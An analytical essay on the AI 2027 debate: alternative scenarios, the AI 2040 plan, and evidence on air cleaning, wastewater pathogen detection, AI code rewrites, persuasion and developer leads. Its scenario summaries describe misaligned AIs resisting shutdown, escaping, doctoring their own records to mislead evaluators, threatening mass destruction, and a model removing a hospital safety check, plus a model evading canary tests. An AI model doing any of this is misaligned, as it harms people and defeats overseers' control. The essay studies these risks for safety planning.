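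Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write his own version of AI 2027. He wanted a page on defensive technologies and other preparations people could start immediately, a page on the point where events diverge from the original, and up to three more on what follows, ending in about 2035. The story would have to explain how the misaligned AIs fail to take over after winning the trust of companies and politicians, or why they fail to win it. Kokotajlo predicted that Buterin would get stuck on practical questions such as who would build the loyal analysers. If nobody knows how to build them before 2028, Agent-5 may already be working against anyone who tries. Kokotajlo said he hoped to be wrong, and he set Davidson a similar task.

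None of the 53 comments under the post is by Buterin, and he does not appear to have published such a scenario. Writing one is a fair way to expose missing steps, but it is hard for anyone. Lifland told AXRP that the authors themselves had tried for a while to write a slowdown ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic.

A LessWrong user, shanzson, took up the challenge with a story inspired by Buterin's essay. *shanzson AI 2027 Timeline* follows AI 2027's race ending until early 2028, when a household robot kills a person and military drones attack the wrong target. The US restricts robots and requires safety tests. Later, a struggling AI company secretly releases a virus, hoping people will blame OpenBrain. In 2029, a new president takes over OpenBrain's models, and China agrees to pause AI development in exchange for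 drugs and vaccines. The pause delays AI development by at least five years.

Kokotajlo thought shanzson's story became implausible in early 2028. He argued that Agent-4, though misaligned, would gain nothing from killing someone at home and would bring suspicion on itself. If it worked on household robots or self-driving cars, it would honestly try to make them safe. shanzson answered that hackers might tamper with a robot, or that a more primitive model might go wrong by accident. That is reasonable, but it makes humanity's survival depend on the luck of such a disaster happening. Buterin's defences play almost no part in the story.

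### Three companies a month apart

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario from the authors' own organisation, AI Futures Project, is a fuller test. Steven Veld wrote it with help from Kokotajlo and Lifland. It differs from AI 2027 mainly in that OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it at the start of 2027, and Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down. Veld also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent.

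The close race leads companies to release powerful AI sooner, so its failures are public. A NeuroMorph model removes a safety check to speed up a hospital's medication software, although it knows about the risk of overdose, and four patients die. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain's share is 3%. Elaris trains Elara-3 using NeuroMorph's research on reading a model's internal activity, and Elara-3 turns out to be aligned. The two companies then merge.

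When a memo about Agent-4's misalignment leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has doctored its own records and casts enough doubt on Elara-3 that the human experts are unsure. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway. By then it has escaped and allied itself with DeepCent's misaligned AI, and more than a dozen governments that fear American dominance later agree to use it. The US government moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, and Elara-3 starts to catch up.

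The two misaligned AIs estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%, and they expect to fall further behind. They threaten mass destruction and offer a settlement in which humans keep Earth, DeepCent's AI gets half of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. Elara-3's side would probably win a war, but it accepts the terms to avoid the deaths and the risk of losing everything.

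This world has much of what Buterin asked for, including strong rivals and at least one trustworthy AI, and humanity survives in it. His filters and sensors would also have helped even if they never had to stop an attack, because Agent-4's bargaining power comes from the harm it can threaten. Yet Elara-3 recovers only because one company absorbs its competitors' resources, the kind of concentration Buterin opposes. Veld says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

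In his commentary, Veld gives aligned AIs two advantages. Their account of themselves is true, which makes it easier to defend, and people who recognise this will give them support and computing power. Misaligned AIs, however, can act without permission and attack in whichever domain favours offence. He thinks Agent-4 and its ally would have won if they had had more time before Elara-3 overtook them. Kokotajlo found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, and thought there might have been a world war instead. He also admitted a flaw in AI 2027's slowdown ending, where Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down.

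### International control

If rivalry between companies can't be relied on to produce an aligned AI in time, governments could try to stop the race. In the 2025 thread, Kokotajlo said he wanted international coordination to govern the development of advanced AI. He called this a single hegemon only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. He believes offence generally beats defence with AI, but thought coordination could work even so. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, objected that any of the Council's five permanent members could veto a binding treaty.

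In July 2026, Kokotajlo and five co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed version of the Plan A that Scott Alexander supports. It is a recommendation, not a forecast. The plan starts with the United States and China, whose governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, they use the extra decade to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely. Change continues during the delay, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans are in paid work.

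*A short summary of AI 2040* describes a pause, after which training resumes under rules that require every leading company to publish its algorithms and give others access to its models. Sharing algorithms would also help the defenders Buterin describes, by making it harder for any developer to get six months ahead.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the treaty breaks down, the plan's slowdown could leave the world ready for a much faster burst of AI progress than it would otherwise have had. This matters little to someone who already puts the risk of extinction at 99%, but for someone who puts it at 10% and thinks limited computing power would have prevented such a burst, the plan could make matters much worse. The authors' safeguard is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", under which the US would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips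 would need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running.

Some readers want a stricter plan. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2040*, one called for penalties on publishing new AI techniques, fearing that someone would find a way to build a superintelligence on modest hardware. The authors' side replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. They also said that Plan S, a much longer shutdown, might be even better than Plan A. A staff member at Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, would rather restrict the supply of chips than hold back algorithms, and thinks this alone would in many cases gain 15 to 30 years.

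## The evidence on defence and on the gap between AI developers

Two questions in this dispute can be studied separately. One is whether filters, sensors, secure software and loyal advisers would work if the people building them had strong AI they could trust. The other is whether those people would have such AI, which depends largely on how far ahead the leading developer is. Most of the field data are about disease.

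### Cleaning the air

Buterin's calculation depends on better air quality cutting transmission by a factor of 4. Neither of two randomised trials in care homes found a reduction close to that.

Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, randomly assigned 95 English homes either to receive portable HEPA filters, which trap very fine particles, or to carry on as usual. The filters went into communal rooms and the bedrooms of residents who agreed, and staff recorded symptoms for one winter. Among 1,158 residents of the 91 homes that did not withdraw, those in homes with filters had an average of 0.99 respiratory infections and the others 1.04. The adjusted ratio was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.33, so the filters may have prevented about a third of infections, or none. If most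 residents catch their infections inside the home, a fourfold cut in transmission should have lowered the ratio to around 0.25 or less.

However, staff mostly ran the filters on the lowest setting because of the noise. According to CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, two air quality scientists, Joseph Allen and Linsey Marr, independently calculated that the filters cleaned a room's air only once or twice an hour. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends five times. Some residents, many of whom had dementia, moved the machines or switched them off. Hay replies that care homes would face the same difficulties outside a trial, and that the result is therefore a realistic estimate of what the filters achieve.

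The amount of virus lingering in a room is roughly inversely proportional to the total rate at which clean air replaces the old. If a room already gets two air changes an hour, adding one or two more reduces the virus by a third to a half, but the fourfold cut Buterin needs would take about six more. Even that would do little about infection at close range, when one person breathes in what another has just breathed out.

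Ultraviolet light can clean air much faster, but evidence from occupied buildings is limited. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) tested conventional germicidal units in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian care homes, but not in residents' own rooms. Over 110 weeks, they alternated six-week periods with the units on and off. They counted 227 infections with the light on and 248 with it off, a ratio of 0.91 (0.77 to 1.09). They later added an analysis of the weekly trend, which found a statistically significant 12.2% reduction.

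Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength that can safely shine on people, within exposure limits, so it can treat a whole room while they are in it. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, cite an experiment in which light levels like theirs had the same effect as 35 to 184 air changes an hour. They followed 12 Danish care homes for six months. In the one home with lamps only in its common rooms, residents got infections needing hospital treatment at 12% of the rate in the ten homes without lamps. In another home, with lamps in the bedrooms too, residents got them at 69% of that rate, but the interval (23% to 207%) was wide enough to include no effect.

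Extra light is unlikely to make people less safe, so something other than the lamps probably explains part of the better result. The researchers did not assign the homes at random, and staff cleaned the common rooms daily in the more successful home but only weekly in the other home with lamps. At least one author is affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and want a randomised trial.

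Better tests are under way or finished. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial of 848 conventional UV units in 12 nursing homes. Some units have a hidden filter that blocks the light, so nobody in the homes can tell which ones work. The trial's second winter ended in April 2026. A Canadian trial, *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly*, compared far-UVC with placebo lamps in 550 participants and finished in May 2025, but its results do not seem to be public.

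Neither trial can test Buterin's factor of 4 for a whole population, because people also infect one another in places without lamps. Researchers would have to treat most of the indoor spaces in some towns and compare them with similar towns. This might be hard, judging by results from schools. Mass General Brigham's *HEPA purifiers alone may not be enough in schools* reports that in a study of 200 classrooms, exposure to airborne viruses remained high even in rooms with purifiers.

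There seems to be no public count of far-UVC lamps in use. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) lists regulatory uncertainty and a lack of common safety and performance standards among the obstacles to installing them, even in healthcare.

### Detecting a new pathogen

Detection has produced better results, even with untargeted sequencing (metagenomics), which Buterin wants because it can pick up unknown germs. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes CASPER, a network that uses this method on sewage. It covers 27 sites in nine states, serving 13 million people, or about 4% of Americans. In 1,206 samples taken over two years, its measurements of Covid, influenza A and RSV (a common respiratory virus) rose and fell with those from conventional tests.

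SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit in the network, reported that CASPER had detected a single case of measles in an area of more than a million people. SecureBio has now detected measles 21 times but doesn't know how many cases it missed. Its fastest response so far took seven days, from a sample taken on 9 March 2026 to a local health partner hearing about it on 16 March. SecureBio thinks it can reduce this to five days, and eventually to three with heavy investment. That would make a large difference early in an epidemic, because an outbreak that doubles every three days grows about fivefold in a week.

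Slow processing can use up most of the early warning from wastewater testing. The North Carolina health department's *NCWMN Quarterly Newsletter* (2025) describes measles in Texas wastewater samples collected 10 days before Houston confirmed the cases. If results take seven days, only three days of warning remain.

Finding measles, a familiar virus, doesn't prove that the network would recognise an engineered one. But sensors would have an unusually good chance of detecting Consensus-1's slow, silent weapons. If the weapons shed genetic material into sewage as they spread, analysts would have far longer than a week to notice.

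Once a virus is detected, somebody has to act. Center for Health Security (2026) imagines an unfamiliar respiratory virus turning up in the sewage of three American cities, with data available within 24 hours. It asks who would decide whether this was laboratory contamination or the next pandemic, and who would have the authority to respond.

AI already does part of this job. SecureBio gives flagged sequences to the most advanced commercial models, along with reference tools and criteria, and has them handle the clear-cut cases. This has cut the work for human reviewers by about 80%. It helps defence, but it also shows how Kokotajlo's objection could apply in practice. In the scenario, the best available model would belong to OpenBrain or DeepCent, and a misaligned one could leave every sensor running and mark the crucial sequence as harmless.

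Health agencies could guard against this by using models from several developers and having people recheck a random sample. They could also secretly add harmless artificial sequences to the data and count how many the models flag, though a very capable model might recognise the test. To test the whole system, they could place harmless fragments in several cities' sewers, which would show how often it catches something new and how long it takes.

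Testing for known germs reaches many more people. By 2024 the CDC's national wastewater system had more than 1,800 sites serving about 45% of Americans and could test for 31 targets, according to Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024*. When H5N1 bird flu spread among dairy cattle, the number of sites testing for H5 rose from 25 in 2023 to 551 in 2024. A small untargeted network could therefore discover a new pathogen, and the larger one could then look for it across the country.

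Grimm argues in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* that the US could transform its detection of unknown pathogens within two to three years. The Lungfish project (2026) has more than 20 wastewater sites and also sequences air samples. But even the established system has trouble keeping its funding. ASM, a society of microbiologists, warned that the CDC would have no money for it after 30 September 2026. Ladyzhets (2026) then reported in *National COVID-19 trends, September 29* that data from about 200 sites would pause while the CDC awarded a new contract. The CDC expected the gap to be brief.

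### Rewriting software

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The project had about 535,000 lines of code. One engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's AI, finished the port in 11 days.

Rust's compiler rejects many memory-handling mistakes that Zig leaves the programmer to catch, and attackers often exploit them. Owners of old software have long known this, but rewriting a large program could take a team years and introduce new bugs. If rewriting becomes this much easier, Buterin's hope of replacing insecure code on a large scale looks much more realistic. Hospitals and power stations will still be slower to change than Bun, because their software often runs on specialised equipment that they can't easily switch off to install a new version.

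A successful port is also weak evidence that the AI that wrote it is trustworthy. Tests show only that the new program behaves like the old one in the cases they cover, so a hostile AI could hide a flaw elsewhere. Formal verification could partly solve this problem. The AI can write a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, and a small, separate checker can confirm that the proof is valid. Defenders could then use code from an AI they didn't trust, provided that the specification included every property they needed and the chip was sound. This is perhaps the best technical answer to Kokotajlo's question of who would build the defences.

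The balance between attackers and defenders depends on speed as well as skill. Researchers could measure it by recording, for each flaw found by AI, when the developer fixed it, when most users installed the fix, and when attackers began to exploit the flaw. Publishing a fix can help attackers target users who haven't installed it yet, because they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Faster discovery therefore does little to protect a hospital that takes six months to update.

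### Resisting persuasion

AI is already more persuasive than skilled humans in some settings. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Covert persuasion worked much less well than open persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) had a chatbot quietly argue against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

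This is mild evidence against Buterin's fear that an AI might slowly talk the public out of defending itself without anyone noticing. It also weakens the case for his remedy, because an assistant that detects hidden manipulation would protect people from the method that barely worked but not from open argument, which was effective, and Agent-5 also advises officials openly.

An assistant might still help by supplying the other side of the argument. A direct test would give half the participants an AI of their own during the open conversation and measure how much of the 21-point shift remained. It should also vary the assistant's capability, since Buterin assumes that a slightly weaker AI is enough. Persuasion can push people towards the truth as well as away from it, so the researchers would need to include claims with known answers to check whether the assistant makes people harder to mislead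 without making them ignore good arguments.

### How far apart the developers are

The leading American companies look closer together than those in the scenario, judging by their released models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On this evidence, at least two companies are well under three months apart, which Kokotajlo said would make him more hopeful.

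But public releases don't reveal what companies have in their laboratories. A real company could keep its best models for its own research at first, as OpenBrain does, so two firms might release equally good products while one of them was months ahead internally.

How much those months would matter depends on the speed of progress. METR's usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A six-month lead then makes the leader's time horizon about 3.2 times as long:

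2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

At OpenBrain's pace in the scenario, the same lead is worth about 26 years of algorithmic progress.

| Lead | Ratio of time horizons, doubling every 7 months | Ratio of time horizons, doubling every 3.6 months | Algorithmic progress at the scenario's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4 years |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 13 years |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 26 years |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 | 39 years |

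The seven-month doubling was METR's older estimate. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR updated its figures, calculated that the pace had risen to about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Its author expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

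Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the measure, notes that the AI Futures Project has called it the best available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. But a threefold advantage in task length doesn't mean a threefold advantage in politics or war. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that several measures of AI progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that the same may not be true of tasks whose results are hard to check. Winning a government's trust and planning a city's defences are both tasks of that kind.

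The 26-year figure also overstates the lead, for two reasons that *AI 2027* gives. First, it covers only better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress, and the rest comes from more computing power. Second, faster research reaches its limits sooner. In one of the scenario's examples, human researchers would run out of ways to make a certain kind of model cheaper after 5 to 10 years, and AIs working 100 times as fast would run out after 18 to 37 days.

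With the same limits, OpenBrain would run out of improvements after 5 to 10 weeks at a year of progress per week. If a rival started the same sprint six months later and went equally fast, the gap would peak at 5 to 10 years of progress and stay there for about four or five months before the rival began to catch up. The real limit could be much higher if AIs discovered entirely new methods, and the rival would need enough chips to run its own sprint.

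A lead of four or five months is a short time to build a robot army, but it may be long enough to shut rivals out in the ways Lifland described. The length of the lead therefore matters less than whether rivals keep their computing power and access to customers while it lasts.

To find out how close the race is, governments or independent auditors would need to know when each company first had a given capability internally and when it released a product. They would also need to know how much computing power each company could still use if the leader tried to outbid it.

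Even a tie would not give defenders an AI they could trust if similar training leaves every company's AI with the same flaws, as Demski feared. Benchmark scores can't reveal shared flaws, but auditors could look for them by running the same alignment tests on each company's internal models and checking whether the models fail in the same places. If one company's model reliably caught deception that another's concealed, competition would offer some protection. If the models missed the same things, a city that bought its sensors, software and advice from three different companies could still be exposed to a flaw shared by all three.
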